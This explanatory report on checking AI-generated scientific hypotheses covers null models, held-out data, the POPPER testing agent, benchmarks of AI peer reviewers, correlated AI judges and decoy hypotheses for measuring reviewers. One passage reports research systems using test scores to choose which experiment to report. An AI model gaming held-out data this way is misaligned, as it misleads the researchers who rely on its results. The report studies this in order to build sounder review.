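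A reviewer can also run a control on the AI system by shuffling the patients' outcomes, so that no gene has any real relation to them, and giving it the shuffled data. If the system returns another confident hypothesis with a plausible mechanism, its confidence on the real data is weak evidence that the link is real.

### Data that the system has not seen

Held-out data are data that the researcher sets aside before anyone looks for a pattern. A fluke found in the rest of the data will usually disappear in the held-out data. A real effect will usually remain but shrink, because the strongest result in a search tends to be exaggerated by chance.

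A test needs more new data if luck inflated the original correlation. If CDO1's true correlation is 0.70, measuring about 14 new cell lines would give an 80% chance of a significant result. If the true correlation is 0.40, the test would need about 47 for the same chance. A team that measured only 14 could easily miss the weaker link and wrongly conclude that it was false.

Held-out data no longer provide an independent check on a result once someone uses them to choose what to report. Luo and colleagues tested whether the two research systems use test data this way by giving them five finished experiments to choose from. Both systems' selection programs had access to the test scores. In the normal version, the experiment that did best in training also did best on the test data. In the altered version, the researchers reversed the test scores, so the experiment that did worst in training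 had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the experiment that did worst in training in the normal version but chose it 49% of the time in the altered one. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

A language model may have read papers about a public dataset in training, so the dataset may not provide a fresh test of the model's hypothesis. The safest choice is data collected after the hypothesis was written down, ideally from an experiment designed to prove it wrong. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that an agent without access to experiments mostly reshuffles the hypotheses that its existing data appear to support, however many models and statistical tests it tries.

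New data from a similar group of people will repeat the bias of the old data if the same common cause affects both. A second survey would probably find vitamin D and depression linked again, since it would also include people with poor diets.

### POPPER: testing one implication after another

Many hypotheses are too broad for a single test, and a reviewer may want to keep testing until the answer is clear. Ordinary p-values don't allow this, because someone who can stop whenever the results look good will eventually get a good result by chance. Huang and colleagues built POPPER, a system of language-model agents, to allow repeated testing with a fixed limit on how often false hypotheses are accepted. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute its claims.

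One agent reads the hypothesis and the column names of the available datasets, but not the data. It proposes a prediction that should hold if the hypothesis is true, and a matching null, which should hold if the hypothesis is false. A separate language model rejects predictions that have too little to do with the hypothesis. Another agent then writes code, runs the test and reports a p-value. POPPER converts this into an e-value, a measure of evidence that can be multiplied from one test to the next:

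e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

The published example implies κ = ½, which makes e = 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.25 gives an e-value of 1, which leaves the running product of e-values unchanged. Smaller p-values raise the product and larger ones lower it. To keep the false acceptance rate at or below α, POPPER accepts the hypothesis only when the product reaches 1/α, which is 10 when α is 10%.

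The method works like a series of fair bets. A gambler starts with $1 and stakes everything on each test. If the hypothesis is false, no bet has a positive expected profit, so the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most one in ten, no matter when the gambler stops. The drawback is a stricter standard for each result. A single test needs a p-value of 0.0025 to reach $10 by itself, although three tests at 0.05 would also reach it.

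Huang and colleagues show how POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of IL-2:

| Test | p-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| ZAP70's protein binds to proteins in the IL-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| ZAP70's activity rises and falls with that of IL-2 pathway genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| Variants that change ZAP70's activity also change the pathway's activity | none (test failed to run) | – |
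| Rare variants in ZAP70 go with immune traits related to IL-2 | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

The last total comes from counting the failed test as a p-value of 1, which halves the total. It is still well above 10, so POPPER accepted the link.

The guarantee depends on each null being true whenever the hypothesis is false, and the second test probably breaks this condition. ZAP70 is active mainly in certain immune cells, and so are many of the genes in the IL-2 pathway. A tissue with more of these cells will show more activity in both, whether or not ZAP70 regulates IL-2. The small p-value could therefore come from differences in the number of these cells. Because POPPER is designed to reject the null, not the hypothesis, a badly chosen null makes a false hypothesis look good.

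Huang and colleagues measured POPPER's accuracy on links between genes and IL-2 and on a mixed set of published findings from biology, sociology, economics and other fields. They created false links by shuffling the columns of the data. The table compares POPPER with a version without the relevance check and with Fisher's combined test, an older way of pooling p-values that assumes the tests are independent.

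| Method | True IL-2 links accepted | False IL-2 links accepted | True mixed links accepted | False mixed links accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 58% | 8% | 64% | 10% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 90% | 34% | 61% | 13% |
| Fisher's combined test | 80% | 26% | 74% | 31% |

POPPER kept false acceptances at about the intended 10%, and the other methods did not. On the IL-2 links, it did this mostly by being stricter, because its d′, which measures how well a method separates true links from false ones, was similar to the others' (about 1.6, compared with 1.7 without the relevance check and 1.5 for Fisher's test). On the mixed set, it also separated them better, with a d′ of 1.6 compared with 1.4 and 1.1. In a small comparison on the IL-2 task, nine computational biologists had error rates similar to POPPER's, but POPPER finished 9.7 times faster.

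Shuffling the columns removes every relation in the data, including those from common causes. POPPER's false acceptance rate of 8% to 10% therefore applies only to false links with no pattern in the data. Plausible false links often have a real correlation behind them, and the experiments didn't measure how many of these POPPER would accept.

Of the agents' failures that Huang and colleagues analyzed, 36% involved misreading a p-value, 28% an ineffective test, and 17% a test whose null hypothesis didn't follow from the main hypothesis being false. Performance also depended heavily on the model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model now long out of date, POPPER accepted 78% of the false IL-2 links.

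The limit applies to each hypothesis separately, so testing many hypotheses can still mean accepting many false ones. If POPPER tested 1,000 links, of which 100 were true, and accepted 58% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, it would accept 58 true links and 90 false ones. Huang and colleagues leave it to future work to control the share of accepted links that are false. Bonferroni's correction would raise the required total from 10 to 10,000, but POPPER would then reject many more true links.

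### Which false links each check can catch

| Check | False links it can catch | False links it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the cited sources | Those with an invented or misread source, a reversed effect, or the wrong patients or dose | Those whose sources are themselves wrong |
| Scoring groundedness | Those with steps that no known paper supports | Those that rest on published errors, or on one bad step among many good ones |
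| Auditing logs and code | Those that depend on hidden failures or altered data | Those from an honest analysis of biased data |
| Null model | Those that random choices support equally well | Those with a common cause that the null model ignores |
| Correcting for the number of tests | Lucky results from a long search | Lucky results from a search that no one recorded |
| Negative control | Those with a common cause that also affects the control | Those with any other common cause |
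| Held-out data | Flukes of one dataset | Those with a common cause present in both datasets |
| POPPER | Chance results from repeated testing | Those for which a test's null can fail even though the link is false |

The link between estrogen and Alzheimer's disease might have passed most of these checks. Real papers supported it, and a second survey of the same kind might well have agreed. A negative control could have raised doubts, but the convincing evidence against the link came from trials that randomly assigned women to hormones or a placebo. Random assignment made the two groups similar in health and education before treatment began.

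## What AI judges add and where they fail

Checking one hypothesis properly can take days, and an AI system can propose hundreds in that time. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 British and American scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. An AI judge, a language model that rates or accepts hypotheses or papers, could do some of this checking for a few cents per document. The evidence so far supports using AI judges to search for specific errors, but not to decide whether to believe a link.

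### Searching for planted errors

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The first set of errors was too easy for the models, so Litvak made subtler ones, some by deleting text. The best system, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Litvak also cites a University of Chicago group whose best system found 71.6% of planted errors across eight subject areas.

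These rates are well above those of medical reviewers in earlier trials, who found about a third of major errors, though the errors and papers were different. The models were also cheap, with GPT-5.5 costing about 30 cents per paper. Refine.ink, the other commercial tool, cost about $50 per paper and caught 57 errors, but it found the most errors that the other systems had missed.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statements about preregistration (publishing a study's plan before running it) and about reporting every measure and exclusion. Without those statements, a reader can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and reported the best one, but no system flagged their absence. This is a serious gap for vetting because a case for a hypothesis can mislead without containing a false sentence. For example, someone could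 still argue that estrogen prevents Alzheimer's disease by citing the early studies correctly and leaving out the later trials.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors in the ten papers but made 512 comments. The other comments could be mistakes or could point to real flaws in the original papers. Catching all 93 errors would require reading the comments from every system, and the eleven systems in the published results made 3,641 comments, about 364 per paper.

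### How many of the flags are false

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, also counted false alarms. They took 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all newer than the models' training data, and had language models insert 357 errors. Some errors were subtle, such as a number that differed slightly between the abstract and the main text. Others were blatant, such as a citation that reversed the cited paper's conclusion. Twelve systems reviewed both the altered papers and clean copies.

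The table shows the share of errors that three of the better systems found when given detailed instructions. Each cell gives the figure for astrophysics first, then the one for machine learning. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could run calculations and download papers. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, has to open the cited papers before it judges a citation.

| Type of error | GPT-5.5 | Claude Code | Skepthical |
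|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 18% / 58% | 27% / 60% | 47% / 53% |
| Numbers | 80% / 91% | 91% / 87% | 80% / 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% / 91% | 71% / 71% | 74% / 78% |
| General | 73% / 84% | 56% / 76% | 82% / 84% |
| All | 61% / 81% | 61% / 73% | 71% / 77% |

Citation errors matter most for hypotheses assembled from the literature, and in astrophysics they were the hardest errors to find. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but, according to its logs, never did. In machine learning, the models seemed to recall enough of the literature to catch many wrong citations. A reviewer can't count on such recall in a narrow biomedical field, so the instructions should require the system to open each source.

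Even then, a clean report is only moderately reassuring. If half of all hypotheses misreported a source, and a system caught 47% of these errors without raising false alarms, a clean report would lower the probability of a misreported source from 50% to about 35%. If the system caught 27%, as Claude Code did, the probability would fall only to 42%.

Instructions greatly affected how many errors the AI judges found. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code a one-sentence request for a referee report, it found 29% of the astrophysics errors and ran no calculations. With detailed instructions, it found 61% and wrote 21 short programs to check the papers' numbers and mathematics. But longer instructions aren't always better. A concise version raised GPT-5.5's score on astrophysics to 69%, almost as high as Skepthical's.

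Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by calculating what share of each system's flags on the clean copies were clearly wrong. The share was below 10% for most systems but depended heavily on the type of flag. Among the stronger systems, 3% of flags about general issues were false, compared with 30% of mathematics flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

The actual rates of false flags may be higher. Zubeldia and colleagues did not count ambiguous flags as false, and AI models judged most of the flags. Skepthical's own mathematics program judged the mathematics flags, which probably favored Skepthical.

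An AI judge can also raise many flags on sound papers even when few of the flags are false. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only about three of the 106 were clearly false. Most published papers have some minor fault, and rejecting every flagged paper would eliminate nearly all of them, so someone has to decide whether each flag affects the paper's conclusion.

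### Deciding whether a proposal is sound

AI judges do much worse when they have to give a verdict on a whole proposal. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,099 research proposals and asked whether each proposal's planned experiments could properly test its hypothesis. They extracted the proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and left out the results. They counted a proposal as sound if the conference's reviewers had given the paper a high average soundness score and as weak if the average was low, and they excluded papers in between.

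They tried two sets of instructions. The strict set told the models to treat a proposal as weak unless it was clearly strong. The table gives the average rates for the 12 models, with the d′ and c calculated from those averages.

| Instructions | Sound proposals accepted | Weak proposals accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 0.75 | −1.02 |
| Strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 0.49 | 0.60 |

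The strict instructions made the models accept far fewer proposals, but did not make them better at telling sound ones from weak ones. If 10% of a list were sound, 12% of the accepted proposals would be sound under the standard instructions and 17% under the strict ones. That gain is small, and the strict judge would reject almost two thirds of the sound proposals.

The same change in wording also affected models very differently. Under the standard instructions, GPT-5.4 was one of the more balanced judges, accepting 75% of sound proposals and 35% of weak ones. Under the strict instructions, it rejected every proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 went from accepting 97% of sound proposals and 72% of weak ones to accepting 66% and 28%, which is a reasonable filter. Someone who writes "be critical" in the instructions therefore can't predict the effect without testing it on the model in question. (Newer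 models have since replaced both.)

The conference reviewers had seen each paper's results, so they may have marked some papers down for reasons the models couldn't see. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still accepted 64.8% of the proposals the researchers called unsound. Both sets of labels are opinions about experimental design, and neither shows which hypotheses were true.

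Good writing can also mislead AI judges. The models in the JUPE experiments accepted more wrong answers when those answers came with an explanation. *BadScientist* (2025) reports that AI reviewers accepted fabricated papers at high rates.

### Learning what experts find plausible

A judge that accepts too much could still be useful if it ranked hypotheses in the right order. Bao and colleagues gave three models, all now old, the same rating instructions as the thousands of preprint authors in their survey. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the authors' ratings on any measure. The models placed almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the authors gave weak ideas low scores. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points on a nine-point scale.

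Two of the models also rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, one by 1.1 points and the other by 2.3. A funder who used either model to rank a mix of AI and human proposals could favor the AI ones, although the experts' ratings don't support that preference.

Bao and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on pairs of hypotheses that the same author had rated differently. The model gives each hypothesis a score, *s*, and the training adjusts the scores so that this formula predicts the authors' preferences:

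P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If the scores are equal, the formula gives 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's score rises further above B's. On 67% of new pairs, a version trained on biology picked the hypothesis that the author had rated as more probable. The best ready-made scoring model did so on 55%. Bao and colleagues note that reviewers at scientific conferences agree only 61% of the time, but they judged different material.

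This training doesn't depend on whether a hypothesis is true. If an author preferred a false hypothesis to a true one, the training pushes the model to rank the false one higher too. In the survey, "probability" meant how believable a hypothesis sounds, so the model learned to predict plausibility.

Suppose that experts who compare a true hypothesis with a false one prefer the true one 63% of the time, as in BrainBench, and that the model matches their choice 67% of the time, whether or not they are right. The model picks the true hypothesis when it agrees with a correct expert or disagrees with a mistaken one:

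0.67 × 0.63 + 0.33 × 0.37 ≈ 54%

The model might do better than this, because training on many people's ratings can average out their random mistakes, but it can't remove mistakes that most experts share. By contrast, the model that Wen and colleagues trained to forecast AI research learned from published results, so its success is evidence that it can predict outcomes, not just opinions.

Newer models without special training also have trouble predicting experts' preferences. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested them on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test included only pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked that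 researcher's favorite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The margin of error on the model's score is about ten points either way. None of the other models did clearly better than chance.

The researchers' advantage over the models depends on their discussions. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The models had no discussion, and in a comment on the post announcing *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

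Some of the models' failures had identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also favored proposals that closely answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals came from different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which they came from the same question.

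Forecasts of unpublished experiments are a better test of whether a model can recognize true hypotheses. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of such a test, called Bio-Probe. Seven academics supplied 21 experimental results that they had not yet shared publicly, and the model estimates the probability that each experiment supports a given hypothesis. The model can't have read the answers, and experts' opinions don't affect the score. But with only 21 results, a model whose forecasts favored the correct outcome on 14 of them might still be guessing.

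### Nine judges worth about two votes

A common remedy for unreliable judges is to have several of them vote. This works well if they make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it.

Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated. If *k* judges each have errors with variance σ², and each pair of judges has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

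(σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With *n* independent judges, it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The average correlation was 0.391, so for nine judges

n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

Adding a tenth similar judge would raise this only to 2.21, and no number of judges could raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine AI judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine members of the panel agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. On all four sets of questions that Kohli tried, the panel was equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes, though none of the sets involved scientific hypotheses.

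*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family, instruction style or training run did not eliminate their shared errors.

Ignoring these correlations can make a weak link look almost certain. Suppose each judge accepts 80% of true links and 40% of false ones, so one acceptance doubles the odds that a link is true. If nine independent judges all accepted a link, the odds would rise 512-fold (2⁹), and a probability of 10% would become 98%. If the nine judges are equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones, the odds rise about 4.5-fold (2^2.18), and the probability becomes about 33%. The true probability could be lower if the model that proposed the link shares the judges' mistakes.

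Pooling worked much better in Litvak's test because it combined the systems' flags into one list instead of taking a majority vote. If only one of nine judges flags a cited trial that doesn't exist, a majority vote discards that flag. The combined list keeps it but is longer and has more false alarms. A person can check a flag like this one by looking up the trial.

### Dividing the work

For each serious candidate, a reviewer can have two or three different models search for errors and combine their lists. The reviewer should tell the models which types of error to look for, and have them open every cited source and quote the passage that supports or contradicts the claim. A person can then check each quotation in a minute or two, starting with the steps that the conclusion depends on. Reported errors in mathematics need the most care, so it helps to ask for a calculation that someone can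 rerun.

People should be mainly responsible for finding what is missing. Before reading the AI's flags, the reviewer can list what a complete case would contain, such as the number of analyses the system ran, the data it excluded and any trials that failed. This gives a model specific items to search for, but no one has tested whether it would catch the kinds of omissions that every system missed in Litvak's test.

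If a list is too long for people to read, a lenient AI judge can remove some of the weakest proposals. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are sound. A judge with the average rates from SoundnessBench's standard instructions would remove 234 weak proposals and 8 sound ones, leaving reviewers about a quarter less to read. Under the strict instructions, it would remove 721 weak proposals and 64 sound ones, which makes sense only for a funder willing to lose most of the good ideas. Rates for biomedical proposals could be quite different.

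For now, people should decide how likely a link is to be true, even though they aren't very good at it. AI verdicts can inform that decision, but several models that agree should count as little more than one or two opinions. A specialist's opinion probably adds more than another model's, because people and models tend to find different things difficult, as they did in BrainBench.

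## Designing the review and measuring its errors

A good explanation can sway the people who make the final decision. A laboratory or funder can arrange its review to limit that influence and can measure how often its reviewers accept false links. The table sets out one process for doing both. Researchers have tested some of the steps only on other tasks, and others come from fields far from hypothesis review.

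| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Reviewers see the bare claim and record a probability before reading the explanation | Tested on other tasks, with mixed results |
| Reviewers write the best rival explanation | Borrowed from medical diagnosis |
| Reviewers read the AI's case and the results of source and data checks, then record a second probability | Proposed |
| The funder decides what to test from the probability, the cost and the possible gain | Proposed, from decision theory |
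| Staff hide decoys, which are hypotheses known to be false, among the real candidates | Borrowed from forensic laboratories and airport security |
| Staff tell reviewers which links turned out to be true | Tested on quiz questions |

### A probability before the explanation

Reviewers should read the AI's text late in the review because people may give it more weight when they read it first. *First Impressions* (2026), a consumer study, found that AI summaries influenced people's opinions of products more when people read them before customer reviews than when they read them after. The customer reviews had the same influence in either order.

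*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, tested ways of making people think before they accept AI advice. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified it correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them. When the AI was wrong, these three obstacles together reduced how often people followed its suggestion from 64% to 48%, and raised how often they found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People with no AI found it in 49% of the same cases.

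Overall accuracy hardly changed (57% with the obstacles and 56% without). This implies that the obstacles made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right, with about 67% correct instead of 72%. Participants also found the obstacles more complex to use. Buçinca and colleagues detected no difference between the three obstacles, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helps more than simply waiting.

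Answering before seeing advice can make people resist it, whether it's good or bad. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had already recorded an answer. After seeing the AI's answers, the second group changed only 70 of its own 10,560, or about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI. Accuracy was about the same in both groups (91% and 90%), so answering first seems to have changed how readily the radiologists reported findings more than how well they could tell true findings from false ones. Answering first didn't slow the radiologists down, as both groups averaged just over three minutes per image.

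Two experiments with physicians had different results on whether it is better to see an AI's advice before or after making a diagnosis. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports that physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing the advice were the most accurate and better at telling right advice from wrong. They seem to have studied the case more thoroughly. But in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 70 clinicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The group that saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps.

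The AI in that trial scored at least as well alone as either group of clinicians did with its help, so following it did little harm to their scores. A reviewer who follows a system whose proposed links are mostly false will do much worse. Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the AI's answers were not independent once it had been given the clinicians' answers. Reviewers should therefore not show their first estimates to any AI system they consult later.

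When people already answer before seeing an AI's advice, adding more safeguards may not help much. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), all 400 participants answered first. Some then saw the AI's advice with a warning, some saw it with its uncertain words highlighted, and some saw hints instead of a direct answer. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally reduced useful reliance too. Other safeguards have failed on harder tasks. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) found that they did not protect people against AI errors when the task was to read a document and write a response. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three similar measures failed to reduce bias in judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

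Asking reviewers to estimate a link's probability before they read the case for it is an unreliable way to make them more accurate, but it takes little effort and helps measure how much the case moved them. Suppose a reviewer gives a link a 10% chance after reading the claim and 40% after reading the case for it. The odds have risen from 1:9 to 2:3, a factor of six. The reviewer should then be able to point to evidence in the case that is six times as likely if the link is true as if it is false.

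### A rival explanation

Before reading the AI's case, the reviewer can also write down the best way to explain the known evidence without the link. For low vitamin D and depression, the alternative explanation is that a poor diet causes both. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), such safeguards come from fields such as medicine and aviation, and one of them requires a doctor to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

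The reviewer then asks how likely the evidence would be if the rival explanation were right. A survey that finds less vitamin D in depressed people is about as likely under either explanation, so it should barely change the reviewer's probability. A trial in which randomly assigned vitamin D relieved depression would be much less likely if diet alone explained the link.

A clever reviewer can think of a rival explanation even when a link is true, so finding one is weak evidence against the link. A rival is more useful for choosing a test, because the best test is one for which the two explanations predict different results. A reviewer who can't think of a rival could ask a second AI system to argue that the link is false, but should be as suspicious of its argument as of the first system's.

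### Choosing what to test

Reviewers can estimate how likely a link is to be true, but the funder usually knows more about what a test costs and what a missed discovery would lose. Under the rule *pV* > *K*, a link is worth testing when its probability exceeds

p* = K / V

If a test costs $200,000 and missing a true link would lose $1 million, a link is worth testing when it has more than a 20% chance of being true. A funder whose reviewers give well-calibrated probabilities can test every link they rate above 20%.

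If the reviewers only say yes or no, the funder has to tell them how strict to be. A link at the cutoff should have exactly a 20% chance of being true, which requires a likelihood ratio of

L = [p* / (1 − p*)] × [(1 − π) / π]

With a base rate of 10%, L = 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. In the bell-curve model, the likelihood ratio at a cutoff c is e^(c × d′), so the best cutoff is

c = ln(L) / d′

For reviewers with a d′ of 1.2, about the same as the prediction markets on replication, the cutoff is c = 0.81/1.2 ≈ 0.68. The table compares this cutoff with a neutral one for 1,000 proposed links, of which 100 are true.

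| Cutoff | True links tested | False links tested | Cost of tests | Value of discoveries | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (c = 0) | 73 | 247 | $64 million | $73 million | $9 million |
| Set from costs (c = 0.68) | 47 | 91 | $28 million | $47 million | $19 million |

The stricter reviewers miss 26 more discoveries, but the funder gains about $10 million more because it pays for 182 fewer tests. If each test cost only $20,000, the threshold would fall to 2%, well below the base rate. The reviewers should then be very lenient, accepting about 98% of true links and 79% of false ones.

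The loss from a missed discovery is usually the hardest number to estimate. A funder who can't decide whether it is $1 million or $5 million can calculate both thresholds, 20% and 4%, and discuss only the links that fall between them.

### Making decoys that read like real candidates

The cutoff depends on how accurate the reviewers are, and decoys can measure part of that accuracy. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, has used them since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how its quality staff sent analysts fake cases with known answers, such as blood with a measured amount of alcohol. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 of the 973 cases submitted and had recognized 51 of those 901 as tests. That is about 6%, leaving out 40 firearms cases in which the analysts already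 knew they were being tested.

Hiding the tests matters because people may work differently when they know someone is testing them. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised test samples than on declared ones.

The best decoy hypotheses come from experiments that found no effect and that the reviewers haven't heard about. Suppose a laboratory has tested 40 drugs on retinal cells and 30 of them clearly did nothing. The claim "This drug makes retinal cells swallow at least 50% more debris" is false for those 30 at the dose tested. The claim has to be as narrow as the experiment, since a drug that does nothing in a dish might still help patients. Random pairs of terms make poor decoys because many are obviously silly and a few may be true. A small trial with no significant result is also a poor source, because it could have missed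 a real effect.

Staff can then ask the AI system that wrote the real proposals to write a case for each failed drug, using the same instructions and format. The system must not have access to the failed experiment. Reviewers see only the real proposals that the system ranked highly, so staff should rank the decoys in the same way and keep only those that would have made the list. Otherwise the decoys will be weaker than the false links that reviewers normally see.

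A different kind of decoy has a broken argument. Litvak, for example, deleted a sentence explaining how a paper's main outcome was calculated. Wrong numbers also make good flaws, and taking a number from the wrong experiment is more realistic than inventing one. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numerical claims in papers by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported claims used a number that existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A link can be true even if the argument for it is broken, so staff should count these decoys separately from the false links.

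The share of decoys that reviewers catch also depends on how difficult the decoys are. When Zubeldia and colleagues graded their planted errors from subtle to blatant, almost every AI reviewer found more of the blatant ones, and three of the better systems found 57% to 73% of the subtle ones. A funder who uses easier decoys each year could mistake the higher detection rate for better reviewing, so the mix of difficulty should stay the same.

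### Clues, labels and debriefing

Small details can give decoys away. Houston's analysts recognized some because the handwriting was too neat for a police officer's, the case numbers were consecutive, or the fingerprints were in places where no one would hold a crowbar. A decoy hypothesis might be given away by an unusual file name, a missing date or slightly shorter text.

Airports have the same problem with software that inserts images of guns and bombs into X-rays of luggage. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of loose items in a tray but 8% for images of bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners could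 learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons.

To find such clues, staff can ask someone who knows nothing about the subject to separate the decoys from the real candidates. If that person does better than chance, the format probably reveals which candidates are decoys. A specialist's success would be harder to interpret because the specialist may know that the links are false.

The label on a decoy can also be wrong. One Houston analyst reported methamphetamine and cocaine in a sample meant to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the quality staff had contaminated the sample. If several good reviewers accept the same decoy, someone should recheck the experiment behind it.

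Reviewers should know in advance that some proposals will be decoys, but not which ones. The staff who keep the list of decoys should be separate from the reviewers, as they are in Houston, and should remove the decoys before anyone commits money. They should also keep them out of shared databases, where another AI system could find a convincing case for a false link and cite it.

After each round, staff can show reviewers which proposals were decoys, how they know, and what could have revealed it. Houston gives analysts a gift card for spotting a test, charges them a dollar for a wrong guess, and uses the reasons they give to improve the next tests. Decoys are a poor basis for penalizing individuals, though, because a reviewer who accepts two of three isn't clearly worse than one who accepts only one.

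### What a count of decoys can show

Suppose reviewers accept 12 of 30 decoys. The best estimate of the false acceptance rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 59%.

If they accept none of the 30, the rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the same 3/*n* rule that gives an upper limit for base rates.

To estimate a rate near 40% to within 10 percentage points, the funder needs about

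n = 1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.1² ≈ 92

decoys. Comparing two review procedures takes many more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 30%, each procedure would need about 350 decoys.

Houston aims to make 5% of its cases decoys. At that rate, a funder that reviews 200 proposals a year would use ten decoys a year and need about nine years to collect 92. To finish sooner, it could use a higher share of decoys or pool its results with other funders. If three reviewers judge the same 30 decoys, their 90 verdicts aren't independent, because a decoy that fools one reviewer is more likely to fool the others. If the correlation between reviewers' errors is 0.3, the 90 verdicts carry as much information as about 90/(1 + 2 × 0.3) ≈ 56 independent ones.

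Decoys can't measure how many true links reviewers accept, so the funder also needs some links that unpublished experiments have confirmed. With both kinds of test link, it can estimate the base rate of the real proposals. If A is the share of real proposals that reviewers accept, then A = πH + (1 − π)F, and so

π = (A − F) / (H − F)

Suppose reviewers accept 80% of the confirmed links, 40% of the decoys and 48% of the AI's actual proposals. The estimated share of those proposals that are true is then (0.48 − 0.40)/(0.80 − 0.40) = 20%, and about two thirds of the accepted proposals are false.

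A small error in the measured acceptance rate can change this estimate a lot. If the decoys were slightly too easy, and reviewers actually accept 45% of the false links among the real proposals, the base rate would be about 9% and 86% of the accepted proposals would be false. The formula is most useful when it is based on a few hundred test links and its result is checked against real experiments.

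### When false links become rare

As AI systems improve, a smaller share of their proposals should be false, but reviewers may then catch a smaller share of the false ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found this effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), in which people looked for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Riz à Porta and colleagues attribute such misses in baggage screening to a shift in people's readiness to respond. For a reviewer, this shift would mean accepting links on weaker evidence.

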